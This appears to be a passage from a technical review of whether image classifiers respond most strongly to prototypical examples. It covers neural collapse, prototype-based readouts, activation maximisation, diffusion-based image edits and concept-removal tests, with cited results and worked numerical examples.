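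Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured the spread for both training images and new images in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They divided the spread within classes by the spread between class means, so complete collapse would give a ratio of zero. The ratio often came close to zero for training images, but it did not become negligible for new images with any of the networks and datasets they tried. Complete collapse on new images is also implausible regardless of training set size, because it would mean that a network trained on ten images could place every new image exactly on the mean of its correct class.

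More training data reduces the spread of new images' features. When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the features of new images clustered more tightly, while those of training images clustered less tightly. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) gives an upper bound on the difference between the spread of the training images and the spread of all images of the same kind. This bound roughly halves when the number of training images per class quadruples.

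Even the training images may not collapse in the networks that most tests of the prototype hypothesis use. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, report that the typical spread within a class is about 0.00075 times the length of the class mean for MNIST, but 0.33 times for ImageNet. They point out that ImageNet is a much harder task, and that people usually stop training before collapse could finish and randomly crop or alter the training images, which adds variation. Papyan and colleagues did not alter their images in this way, yet considerable spread remained in their ImageNet networks too.

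There is also little reason to train an ImageNet classifier for that long. In Papyan and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on new ImageNet pictures rose from 47.3% to 50.1% for VGG during the last phase of training, but fell from 65.4% to 64.5% for ResNet and from 65.0% to 62.4% for DenseNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of collapse within a normal number of training steps, in tests that included a ResNet-50 trained on pictures of birds and faces.

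The spread that remains within a class can carry a lot of information. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on the five new labels. The features collapsed into five groups as expected, but each group contained two smaller ones, for example one for airplanes and one for dogs. Yang and colleagues reconstructed the ten original labels from these smaller groups and trained a linear classifier on those labels. It classified new images into the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy. The smaller groups remained after 1,000 passes through the training images.

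The average of the "airplane or dog" class lies between two typical looks, as does the average of dogs with upright ears and dogs with hanging ears. Distance from this average would be a poor measure of typicality, even in a network that appears to have collapsed.

### Reading the weights as prototypes

Lake and colleagues suggested that a class's weights could be seen as its stored prototype. *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) treated the weights as prototypes and measured how well they represent the class.

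Many CNNs compute a separate list of features for each position in the image, average these lists, and then apply the weights. Applying the weights first would give the same score. For instance, if a feature is 2 at one position and 4 at another, and its weight is 3, averaging first gives 3 × 3 = 9, and weighting first gives (6 + 12)/2 = 9. The network can therefore be described as comparing every position with one prototype per class and averaging the results.

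But these prototypes do not closely resemble the images in their classes. Boubekki and Clemmensen took a ResNet34 trained on ImageNet and trained it further on MNIST, on STL10 (photographs in ten categories) and on CUB-200 (200 species of birds). They compared each class's weights with the features of its images by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The weights had an average similarity of only 0.46 to 0.51 to the image features, while the actual class averages reached 0.79 to 0.93.

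Training rewards weights for separating classes, which they can do without resembling any class. Suppose a network has features for feathers, a red cap and a yellow throat, and that the averages on these features are (2, 2, 0) for a red-capped bird species and (2, 0, 2) for a yellow-throated one. Feathers don't help to tell the species apart, so sensible weights for the red-capped species are (0, 1, −1). These weights separate the two averages perfectly, but their cosine similarity with the red-capped average is only 0.5.

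The same example shows that this finding need not conflict with neural collapse. If we subtract the average of the two species, (2, 1, 1), the red-capped species becomes (0, 1, −1), which equals its weights. Papyan and colleagues subtracted the overall average before they compared weights with class means, whereas Boubekki and Clemmensen do not mention doing so. The weights can therefore match how a class's average differs from the overall average without matching the class average itself. In that case an image scores high by having a lot of whatever distinguishes its class, so a bird with an unusually red cap would outscore an average one.

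Boubekki and Clemmensen also tested a method, introduced by other researchers in 2024, that replaces the weights and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. It uses k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups by assigning each point to the nearest group centre, moving each centre to the average of its points, and repeating both steps until the groups barely change. Running k-means on the training images of each class produces several averages per class, and a new image gets the class of the nearest average.

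They then moved the comparison to earlier stages of the network. One version compares the features at each position with k-means centres and predicts the class that gets the most matches. Another adds features from two shallower blocks of layers, which preserve more detail. The table gives the percentage of new images each version classified correctly.

| Last step of the classifier | MNIST | STL10 | CUB-200 |
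|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 99.4 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| Five k-means averages per class | 99.4 | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| K-means at each position | 99.4 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| K-means with shallower features | 98.5 | 77.9 | 52.8 |

Replacing the weights with averages lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The features of an ordinary CNN are therefore organised well enough for a prototype rule to work. As with the distance-based classifiers of Vidal Pino and colleagues, this doesn't show that the original network uses such a rule. K-means finds averages in any set of points, and the new last step gives its highest similarity at an average because its formula measures distance, a peak that the original weights don't produce.

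The same objection applies more strongly to networks such as ProtoPNet, which classify images by comparing their parts with learned prototypes. Their designers made closer matches count for more, so a preference for prototypical parts is not evidence about networks without that rule. Training with stored prototypes also changes the features. In Boubekki and Clemmensen's tests, ProtoPNet's prototypes for CUB-200 had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with their own class and 0.97 with everything else, which was very different from the ordinary CNN's arrangement. ProtoPNet classified only 66.4% of the new bird pictures correctly. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues write in *EPIC* that such networks usually need special architectures and training procedures.

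### Typical mixtures of concepts

A prototype can also describe how a network usually reaches a decision. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) defines a prototype as a typical mixture of the concepts that contribute to a prediction. A prototype for "flamingo" might combine a lot of red, some feathers and a little water. The paper's method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), works on networks that are already trained.

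PCX treats each neuron in a chosen layer as a concept. For every training image of a class, it traces the class score back through the network to estimate how much each neuron contributed, producing one list of contributions per image. It then fits a small number of bell-shaped distributions to the lists for each class. The centre of each distribution is a prototype, and its shape shows how much each contribution normally varies and which contributions tend to vary together. Unlike the prototypes that Filus and Domańska extracted, these describe ways of recognising a class rather than its most typical members.

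For a new image, PCX calculates how likely the image's list of contributions is under the clouds for the predicted class. A very low likelihood marks the image as an outlier, and subtracting the prototype's contributions from the image's shows which concepts are responsible. One flamingo photograph was slightly unusual because the network relied more on water and less on red than it did for the prototype.

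Dreyer and colleagues tested whether PCX could pick out ImageNet images from other, closely related animal classes. The score is the chance that PCX ranks a random outlier as more unusual than a random ordinary image, so guessing would give 50%. PCX scored 71% with VGG, 79% with ResNet and 83% with EfficientNet. Using each neuron's strongest response instead of its contribution to the class score gave only 54% to 58%, so the features a network uses for a decision are more characteristic of a class than the features it merely detects.

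They also showed images from unrelated collections, such as textures and scenes, to networks trained on CUB-200. PCX averaged 98.0%, compared with 92.0% for a method that relies on ordinary class probabilities. The 92.0% result suggests that very unusual images tend to get lower probabilities, as the image version would predict. However, a brick wall is a far more extreme case than an odd-looking bird. With networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, another method did slightly better than PCX on average.

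A network's typical mixture can be quite different from what people find typical. For the ImageNet class "carton", the most characteristic concept was a Chinese watermark that covered many of the photographs. The prototype for "Windsor tie" relied heavily on blur because many of the training pictures were low-resolution, and PCX classified an unrelated blurry picture as an ordinary tie. An unusual mixture does not always weaken the response. Some training pictures of cartons contained cats, and the cats' features increased the network's confidence in the "carton" class.

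Like k-means, PCX finds prototypes even if the network uses nothing like them. Its "concepts" also may not be things people could name. Borycki and colleagues looked at the training images that most strongly activated individual channels (groups of neurons that share a filter) in an ordinary ResNet-18. The images looked like a random selection until the researchers added a step to separate the channels' meanings. A typical mixture of neuron contributions is therefore only indirect evidence about visual concepts such as ears, stripes or wheels.

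### Extreme points in a vision transformer

The average may not be the natural reference point for a concept. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, studied DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. They began with the common assumption that a concept is a direction in feature space, and that moving further along it means more of the concept. They built a dictionary of 32,000 such directions, so that adding up about eight of them approximated the features of any image patch.

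In one surprising result, a classifier built on DINOv2 recognised rabbits partly from a concept that was active everywhere except on the rabbit. This activity vanished when the researchers removed the rabbit from the picture, so the concept was not simply a background detector. A classifier can therefore recognise an object partly from the features of patches that do not show it.

Fel and colleagues also found patterns that did not fit the idea of independent directions well. They proposed instead that a patch's features are a sum of several mixtures, each made from a few extreme examples called archetypes. A patch of a rabbit might combine a mixture of animals, one of colours and one of textures, and be closest to the archetypes "rabbit", "brown" and "fluffy".

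This idea comes partly from how transformers work. Each attention head in a transformer takes a weighted average of information from different patches, with positive weights that add up to 1. Such an average always lies within the range of the points it combines, just as any average of 0 and 10 lies between 0 and 10. The outermost points therefore limit what a head can produce, and the network adds up the results from all its heads.

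Suppose the archetypes for fur run from "smooth" at 0 to "fluffy" at 10, and the average cat is at 6. If the response to fluffiness depends on closeness to the fluffy archetype, it will keep rising past the average cat and reach its maximum at 10. Beyond that point, the features no longer resemble those of any real image. A maximum at 10 would contradict the peak version of the prototype hypothesis, but it would also differ from the linear readout, which has no maximum.

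The evidence for archetypes is preliminary, as Fel and colleagues stress. Mixtures of only ten archetypes reproduced the patches of an image more accurately than the dictionary of 32,000 directions did, but they chose the ten archetypes separately for each image, which weakens the comparison. They also found that a straight line between the features of two patches quickly leaves the region where real features lie, while a path through neighbouring patches stays close to it. Mixtures of archetypes would produce this pattern, but other arrangements could too.

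It is also unclear whether the same would hold for a CNN trained on ImageNet labels. The argument from weighted averages depends on attention, which ordinary CNNs do not have. DINOv2's training also compared images with two sets of about 128,000 learned reference points, and Fel and colleagues note that this favours features that are mixtures of landmarks.

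## Images optimised to raise a class score

A more direct way to find where a classifier responds most strongly is to search for the image with the highest class score. If the peak version of the prototype hypothesis is right, that image should show a typical example of its class. If the score keeps rising beyond typical examples, the image should look more like a caricature. Researchers have made many such images, but how they look depends on the constraints of the search as well as on the classifier.

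### Changing an image step by step

Activation maximisation keeps a trained network's weights fixed and changes the image instead. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, looked for an image I that maximises

S(I) − λ × |I|²

Here S(I) is the class score, |I|² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on large pixel values. The search uses the class score rather than the class probability because it could also raise the probability by lowering the scores of other classes.

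The search starts from a blank or random image. At each step, a computer calculates the gradient, which is how quickly the objective would rise if each pixel value increased slightly. It then applies a simple rule, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives as

new image = old image + step size × gradient

Suppose brightening one pixel by one unit would raise the objective by 2, and brightening another by one unit would lower it by 1. With a step size of 0.1, the first pixel gets brighter by 0.2 and the second gets darker by 0.1. After a few hundred such steps, the search usually reaches an image that no small change would improve, although a very different image might score higher. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, ran the search for one neuron from four random starting images and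 got what looked like four variants of a wheel.

Without a penalty, the optimised image usually looks like noise. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If changing each number by one brightness level raises the class score by only 0.0001, changing all of them in the right directions raises it by about 15, and people would hardly notice the difference. Nothing in the objective makes neighbouring pixels change together. Mahendran and Vedaldi also note that a network's behaviour is essentially unspecified for images unlike the natural ones it learned from. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes convolutional blocks as a major source of this fine-grained noise.

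Researchers therefore add constraints. *SALVE* (2025) uses three common ones. A penalty on large pixel values limits the contrast, and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels makes the image smoother. Randomly transforming the image at every step favours patterns that still raise the class score when the image changes slightly, which fine noise usually doesn't.

Mahendran and Vedaldi used similar constraints to produce images for classes such as "black swan" and "tree frog" from three CNNs. Parts of the right animal were easy to identify, and one network's images clearly showed feathers or rough skin, but the parts were fragmented and scrambled. An image evidently does not need a typical arrangement of parts to get a high class score.

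### Exaggerating what is already in a photograph

Mahendran and Vedaldi also started from photographs, using a technique they call caricaturization. They recorded the features of a photograph at one layer of the network and replaced any negative values with zero. They then changed the photograph to increase the weighted sum of its features, using the recorded values as weights. If a photograph has features 4, 1 and −2, for example, the search tries to increase

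4 × feature 1 + 1 × feature 2

The strongest feature gets the largest weight, so the search exaggerates whatever the network already detects most strongly.

For a photograph of a red fox, the result depended on the layer. The earliest layers made the colours more saturated, a later one emphasised the fox's head, and the last layers produced mixtures of fox heads, including several in the background. These pictures show what the network can amplify, but Mahendran and Vedaldi do not report how the score for "red fox" changed as the image changed. The objective also does not compare the fox with an average one, as a human caricaturist might. If the fox had unusually small ears, the search could still enlarge them because the network detected ears.

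This objective partly builds in exaggeration, because a weighted sum grows when its features do. *Probing the Probes* (2025) used a measure that ignores the features' overall size, maximising how closely they pointed in the direction associated with a concept such as "boat" or "horse". The images still exaggerated the concepts' visual features, so large feature values cannot fully explain the exaggeration. Some images also included background such as water or grass, depending on how the researchers had found the direction.

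Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, tried to exaggerate a photograph without losing its original content. They observed that earlier searches from photographs tended to fail in one of two ways. Without a constraint, strange patterns spread across the whole picture, and with a strict limit on pixel changes, the score rose without any visible difference. Their method instead maximises

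class score − λ × distance from the original photograph

where the distance is between the two images' features in an early or intermediate layer. At every step they applied the same 16 random crops and noise patterns to both images. They also adjusted the image's coarse and fine patterns instead of its individual pixels, which made it easier to suppress noise.

The method can show what led to a mistake. When a network misclassified a barber shop as a truck, accentuation turned the shop's wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. But the method can also add features that were not in the original image. When Hamblin and colleagues accentuated the classes that a photograph of an iguana suppressed most, the iguana acquired features of a school bus. They warn that an observer could wrongly conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the original photograph. To reduce this risk,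 they limit the visible changes to regions that already contributed to the score.

They also note that an image which already exemplifies the target should not change. The penalty could produce this result even if the class score does not peak at the prototype. For example, if the class score rises by 3 for each unit of distance from the original and the penalty subtracts 4, the search will stay at the original even though moving away would raise the class score.

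### Keeping the network's activations natural

An optimised image may raise a class score through a different mechanism than natural images do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this with a deliberately deceptive circuit of six units. Part of the circuit distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced during activation maximisation. The final unit responds to feathers in photographs, but the image that maximises it shows a doughnut. Ordinary networks don't contain this circuit, so the result shows only that this is possible.

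To check for a similar problem in ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues introduced path similarity, which compares the activations that two images produce in each layer. Conventional optimised images had much lower path similarity to photographs of their class than those photographs had to one another. Hamblin and colleagues found that accentuated photographs had, on average, higher path similarity to natural photographs of the class than those photographs had to one another.

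This is possible because something near the centre of a group can be closer to its members than they are to each other. Two points at −1 and 1 are 2 apart, but a point at 0 is only 1 from each. The result suggests that accentuated images activate the features that a class's photographs have in common. However, Hamblin and colleagues measured similarity by correlation, which stays the same if every activation doubles. An image that exaggerates all the activations equally could therefore score as well as one at the centre.

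Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, also measured distance. They define a prototype as an image that maximises a class score while its activations stay close to those of natural images. This differs from the psychological meaning of the word, which refers to an average rather than a maximum.

The search starts from random pixels and first makes all classes about equally likely. It then raises the score of the chosen class for up to 512 steps, with a penalty for large differences between neighbouring pixels. At each step it randomly resizes, rotates and shifts the image. Tagade and Rumbelow tried 125 combinations of settings for these random changes, kept the one that gave the highest path similarity to 100 photographs of goldfish, and used it for all the other classes. The objective itself has no term that refers to natural activations.

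The experiment also covered 11 other ImageNet classes on ResNet-18 and InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet), using 100 photographs per class to estimate the average activations. The table shows how close the optimised images and the photographs were to these averages.

| Measure | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, optimised images | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation, photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
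| Rank correlation, photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Layers where the optimised image was closer than the photographs by distance | 55 of 67 | 150 of 223 |

An older visualisation method did much worse on the three illustrated examples. For "Alaskan malamute", its image had an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.53 for the newer method's image.

The distances are better evidence than the correlations, because exaggerating every activation would increase the distances. They suggest that an image with a high class score can be fairly central in most layers. But such an image could still be extreme in the last layer, where the class score is a weighted sum. Even photographs of different classes had fairly similar activations through most of the network, and the groups separated clearly only towards the end. Tagade and Rumbelow also do not compare the optimised images'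 class scores with those of typical photographs, which would have been the most useful comparison for the peak version.

Tagade and Rumbelow used the optimised images to make predictions about photographs. The image for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, while the one for "mortarboard" showed a face much less clearly. They predicted that ResNet-18 would be better at recognising gowns on lighter-skinned people, and collected 50 photographs of each group. Accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people, but with samples this small the difference could easily be due to chance. They also predicted that faces would cause the network to mistake mortarboards for gowns. Accuracy on mortarboards was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25.

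These tests are valuable because the photographs did not come from the search. They also show how a classifier's ideal image can differ from a typical example of the object. The ideal image for "gown", for example, can include a face, which often appears with a gown but isn't part of it.

### Caricatures of faces

Researchers can also avoid the search by exaggerating an image according to a rule that does not involve the network. Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) did this with laser scans of 140 heads in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*. They described each face by how its shape and colouring differed from the average face, and multiplied those differences by a number they called identity strength. At 100% the face was accurate, at 25% it was close to the average face, and at 125% it was a caricature. They rendered each head at five strengths, from five viewpoints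 and under two kinds of lighting, which gave 7,000 images.

Hill and colleagues showed these images to two CNNs trained to recognise people. The larger one was trained on about 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people. They removed the layer that assigns a name and measured the cosine similarity between the features of pairs of images. The table gives the probability that two images of the same person were more similar than two images of different people of the same gender (guessing would give 0.5).

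| Identity strength | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 125% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network | 0.735 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Smaller network | 0.673 | 0.911 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

Accuracy did not fall when the faces became caricatures. The features of caricatures and 75% faces were almost as similar to the accurate face's features as those were to themselves. Faces at 25% and 50% were less similar. Exaggeration helped mainly by making the network's features for different people less similar. Similarity between images of the same person hardly changed on average, although it depended slightly less on viewpoint and lighting.

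Similarity to the accurate face was necessarily highest at 100% and fell slightly on either side, but the ability to tell people apart kept rising or levelled off above 100%.

This is evidence against the idea that recognition is always best for the most accurate or most average version, but only weak evidence about ImageNet class scores. Hill and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which ignores the overall strength of the features, rather than class scores. They tested only one level of exaggeration, and the larger network, at 100%, had no room to improve. It is also unclear whether the typical face should be the average face, which is the prototype of faces in general, or the accurate face, which is the natural reference point for one person.

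### Realistic images from diffusion models

Penalties on pixels can remove noise, but they can't ensure that an image looks like a photograph. Newer methods use a diffusion model, which is trained to turn random noise into a realistic image by removing the noise in small steps. Many diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, can also generate images from a written description.

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) optimises the starting noise and the numerical encoding of the text prompt given to Stable Diffusion, rather than the pixels themselves. The diffusion model turns these inputs into an image, the classifier scores it, and the gradient passes back through both networks to update the inputs. The search can therefore reach only images that the diffusion model can produce.

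Augustin and colleagues turn a photograph of one class into an image of another, such as a magpie into a robin, by maximising the log probability of the target class minus a penalty for changing the background. In a user study, participants rated 76.0% of the results as realistic, compared with 40.4% for an earlier diffusion method. They judged that 81.3% showed meaningful features of the new class, compared with 63.7% for the earlier method.

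The most relevant results for exaggeration come from another use of the method. Augustin and colleagues chose neurons in a ResNet50 that responded to the background of a class, such as sand around fiddler crabs and dry grass around prairie chickens. They then edited photographs to strengthen or weaken each neuron's response while preserving the animal. For comparison, they also used an older method that changes pixels directly and produces much larger responses. Each cell in the table gives the neuron's response and then the probability of the correct class.

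| Photograph | Weakened | Original | Strengthened by DiG-IN | Strengthened by the older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler crab 1 | 0.02; 0.04 | 2.24; 0.93 | 5.74; 0.99 | 9.76; 0.00 |
| Fiddler crab 2 | 0.17; 0.16 | 1.31; 0.86 | 3.10; 0.95 | 10.06; 0.00 |
| Prairie chicken 1 | 0.08; 0.01 | 3.23; 0.87 | 5.88; 0.97 | 14.07; 0.62 |
| Prairie chicken 2 | 0.32; 0.00 | 3.28; 0.57 | 6.78; 0.80 | 14.51; 0.80 |

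Three of the four rows rise and then fall from left to right. But the highest responses all come from the older method, whose images contain mostly artificial patterns. Those patterns, rather than an excess of sand or grass, could have caused the fall. Augustin and colleagues also report only class probabilities, which may fall because another class's score rose. The rise from "weakened" to "strengthened by DiG-IN" is easier to interpret because one method made both edits. It shows that more of a background concept can increase a classifier's confidence even when the original photograph already contains some.

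*CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) restricts the search to a small number of concepts. As in PCX, a "concept" is a channel in the network, whether or not people could name it. The method first chooses a target class by finding a similar image that the classifier assigns to a different class. It then calculates which channels would most affect the target's probability if they changed, and keeps the highest-ranked ones, for example the top 20. While the diffusion model generates the new image, the method blocks the part of the gradient that passes through all other channels.

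Motzkus and colleagues edited 1,000 ImageNet photographs to change the class that a classifier predicted. When they restricted the method to 20 channels, the prediction changed to the target class for 82.1% of images with VGG16, 84.6% with ResNet18 and 84.7% with a vision transformer. Without the restriction, the figures were 95.6%, 95.7% and 91.7%. The chosen channels also accounted for much more of the change in the network's internal processing than randomly chosen ones did.

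However, the method lifts its restriction for the last 50 steps of image generation. Motzkus and colleagues report that this makes the classifier choose the target more often without visibly changing the image's content. Some of the success may therefore come from details outside the selected concepts. Motzkus and colleagues consider hidden adversarial changes unlikely because the diffusion model would have to reproduce them. They acknowledge, however, that the diffusion model could learn the same shortcuts as the classifier from the same training images.

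### Exaggeration and the peak version

If an exaggerated image scores higher than a typical one, and the two differ only in the strength of a concept, the result is evidence against the peak version. It is compatible with the image and edit versions, which can both hold under the linear readout.

A typical-looking result is less informative because the penalty may have stopped the search. Suppose the linear readout for the strength of a zebra's stripes is 3s − 1, and the typical strength is 2. If the search subtracts a penalty of 0.75s² for strong contrast, the objective rises from 1.25 at s = 1 to 2 at s = 2, then falls to 1.25 at s = 3. The search stops at the typical strength, although the class score is still rising. With a weaker penalty of 0.5s², it stops at s = 3, so the researcher's choice of penalty determines whether the zebra looks typical or exaggerated.

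The reverse mistake is harder to make. If the classifier used a distance-to-prototype readout, a contrast penalty would only make the stripes weaker than typical, so it could not explain exaggerated stripes.

Still, not every strange image involves an exaggerated concept. Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures repeat the fox's head rather than exaggerate it. In a CNN that averages features over all positions, filling more of the picture with heads could raise the score even if a typical head produced the strongest response. The scrambled animals suggest that the arrangement of parts affects the class score less than one might expect, but they don't show how the score depends on the strength of a single part.

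If a search uses a diffusion model and produces a typical-looking image, the typicality may come from the diffusion model and not from the classifier being studied. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and tried to use it to add beards to women. A separate classifier detected the intended change in only 1.3% of the results, compared with 74.8% for an earlier method. Oueslati and colleagues explain that their model learned which attributes occur together and suppressed the rare combination.

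Written descriptions can have a similar effect. Before its search begins, *DiG-IN* replaces the original class's name in the photograph's description with the target class's name, so the diffusion model can draw a fairly ordinary robin before the classifier has any influence. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla and colleagues, 2025) searches for a description that makes Stable Diffusion produce a high-scoring image. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that such methods lose information when they express an image as a description, but that this is less serious for classes, whose names usually fit into a description. Including the class name creates a different problem for testing the prototype hypothesis, because the word "robin" is likely to produce a typical robin.

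### When the classifier chooses the edit

An edit chosen because it raised the score cannot show that typicality caused the increase, even if the edit is perfectly realistic. Suppose the typicality of a zebra's stripes has no effect on the classifier. A program makes 100 random changes to a photograph of a zebra, and half of them happen to make the stripes more typical. If a researcher keeps the ten changes that raise the score most, about five of them will make the stripes more typical. Those five might look like evidence that typical stripes raise the score, but the researcher kept only changes that raised it.

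*CoLa-DCE* has this problem even though it limits the number of concepts. It uses the classifier's gradient to select channels whose change should favour the target class. Its high success rate shows that the search works, and the selected channels may explain a particular decision well. But the same procedure would select a watermark or a patch of water if the classifier relied on it. In one of Augustin and colleagues' examples, changing the surface of the water made a classifier label a picture of a fireboat as a great white shark, although the fireboat was still visible and no part of a shark had appeared.

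The appearance of the selected edits can still be informative. In the zebra example, if people who didn't know the scores judged nine of the ten selected edits to have more typical stripes, when chance would give five, that would suggest that typical stripes, or something that tends to accompany them, raise the score. People would also need to judge the rejected edits, because a diffusion model that rarely draws unusual stripes could make nearly all 100 edits look typical.

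Testing the selected edits on a second classifier is a weaker remedy. Its scores were not used to select the edits, so a higher score is no longer guaranteed, but two networks trained on the same photographs may respond to the same background or texture. In a cleaner test, researchers choose the edits before running any classifier, as Hill and colleagues did with their faces, and report those that lower the score as well as those that raise it.

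## Removing a concept from an image

Researchers can test whether a classifier uses a concept by removing the concept from photographs and seeing how the response changes. They choose the concept before running the classifier, so they avoid the circularity of keeping only the edits that raise a score. Removal tests a weaker claim than the prototype hypothesis, but the hypothesis depends on that claim, because a classifier that does not respond to stripes cannot respond more strongly to typical stripes than to unusual ones.

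### The probability drop

The basic measure compares each photograph with its edited copy:

probability drop = class probability on the original − class probability on the copy without the concept

Researchers then average the drops over many images. Suppose a classifier gives three photographs of zebras probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, and gives the copies without stripes 0.60, 0.90 and 0.15. The drops are 0.38, 0.05 and 0.75, which average 0.39. A negative drop means the classifier became more confident without the concept.

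Because the drop is measured in probability, it can be small even when the class score changes a lot. Suppose that removing the stripes always lowers the score for "zebra" by 5, and that the only rival class has a score of 0. If the original score is 10, the probability falls from 0.99995 to 0.993, a drop of less than 0.01. If the original score is 2, it falls from 0.88 to 0.05, a drop of 0.83. A small average drop may therefore mean only that the classifier gave the original images probabilities close to 1.

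Removing a concept also means putting something in its place. A zebra without stripes has a plain coat and looks more like a horse, so some of the drop in the zebra score may come from a higher horse score. For other concepts, the replacement is less obvious. A golf ball that is not a sphere could have many shapes, and the size of the drop may depend on which one the editor chooses.

### Forty-one concepts and their classes

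*A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability drop for 41 concepts, including patterns such as "striped", materials such as "leather", and objects such as "steeple". The researchers paired each concept with an ImageNet class, such as "striped" with zebra and "fin" with tench (a fish), and used 50 photographs of that class.

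The full list of pairs, in the supplement to *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, includes some odd ones, such as "tattoo" with zebra and "asparagus" with stone wall. Few photographs of zebras contain a tattoo, so a perfect editor would return most of them unchanged, and any drop for those would have to come from something other than removing the concept.

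Astolfi and colleagues used GPT-Image-1, a generative model that edits images according to written instructions. They instructed it to remove the concept completely and otherwise keep the image as similar as possible. They then ran the originals and the edited copies through four CNNs trained on ImageNet: VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and the more recent ConvNeXt.

They also calculated how important each concept was to its class. For "striped", they averaged a network's features over 120 photographs of striped things and subtracted the average features of unrelated images to get a direction in feature space that represents stripes. Visual-TCAV then estimates how much the features along this direction contribute to the class's output, counting only the parts of the image where the concept seems to be present. Of the 41 concepts, "striped" had the highest importance, at 0.195 for zebra, and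 "woven" had the lowest, at 0.003 for overskirt.

Astolfi and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether generated images could replace photographs as examples of a concept, so they repeated the calculation with images from three generators. The table shows how closely the results matched those from photographs, and how much the concept's importance fell when GPT-Image-1 removed it from the class images.

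| Source of the example images | Cosine similarity to the direction from photographs | Average difference in importance from photographs | Average fall in importance after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | – | – | 0.031 |
| Flux 1.1 | 0.541 | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.539 | 0.043 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.588 | 0.041 | 0.016 |

The generated examples were a poor substitute. Their directions only partly matched those from photographs, and removing the concept changed their importance scores about half as much. The generated images were also less varied, with an average similarity within each concept of 0.86 to 0.91 in CLIP's features, compared with 0.74 for photographs. The generators apparently draw a narrower range of stripes or leather than photographs show, which could be a problem for anyone who wants to use them to produce atypical versions of a concept.

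Even with photographs as examples, removing the concepts did not bring the importance scores close to zero. The 41 scores average about 0.071, so a fall of 0.031 leaves more than half of the original importance. GPT-Image-1 may have left traces of the concepts, or the scores may partly measure something other than them, such as the shape of a striped animal.

The scores are questionable. For dalmatians, "spotted" had an importance of 0.171 and "dotted" only 0.012, although a dalmatian without dots should look much the same as one without spots. The difference probably comes from the example photographs, which the researchers took from a search engine for "spotted" and from a collection of textures for "dotted". An importance score therefore depends on the choice of examples as much as on the concept.

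### Checking the edit with the same classifier

Astolfi and colleagues reasoned that if the editor had removed the concepts, a larger fall in a concept's importance should go with a larger drop in probability. The rank correlation between the two was 0.656, which they took as evidence that the editor had removed them.

However, both numbers come from the classifier under study and from the same pair of images. Suppose the editor removes no stripes but blurs three photographs by different amounts. The blur might lower the importance of stripes by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, and the probability of "zebra" by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The rank correlation would be 1, even though every edit had failed. This pattern is quite likely, because Visual-TCAV calculates importance from contributions to the class's output, and damage that lowers the output tends to lower the contributions too.

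The check can also miss a successful edit. If a classifier does not use grass to recognise golf balls, removing the grass perfectly will change neither number.

The correlation shows that the two measures of the network's response tend to agree, but it can't show what changed in the picture. To find that out, researchers need a judgement that does not depend on the classifier, such as that of people who look at the edited images.

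### Removing what a hidden unit responds to

Removal can also test a claim about a single unit inside a network. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that names the concept a hidden unit responds to. A language model suggests a concept, an image generator makes five images of it, and the method records the unit's average activation. The language model then uses the results to suggest another concept, and the process normally repeats for ten rounds. For one unit, the starting concept with the highest activation was "pool table", at 0.88. In the third round, the language model suggested "weightlifting", which reached 1.46.

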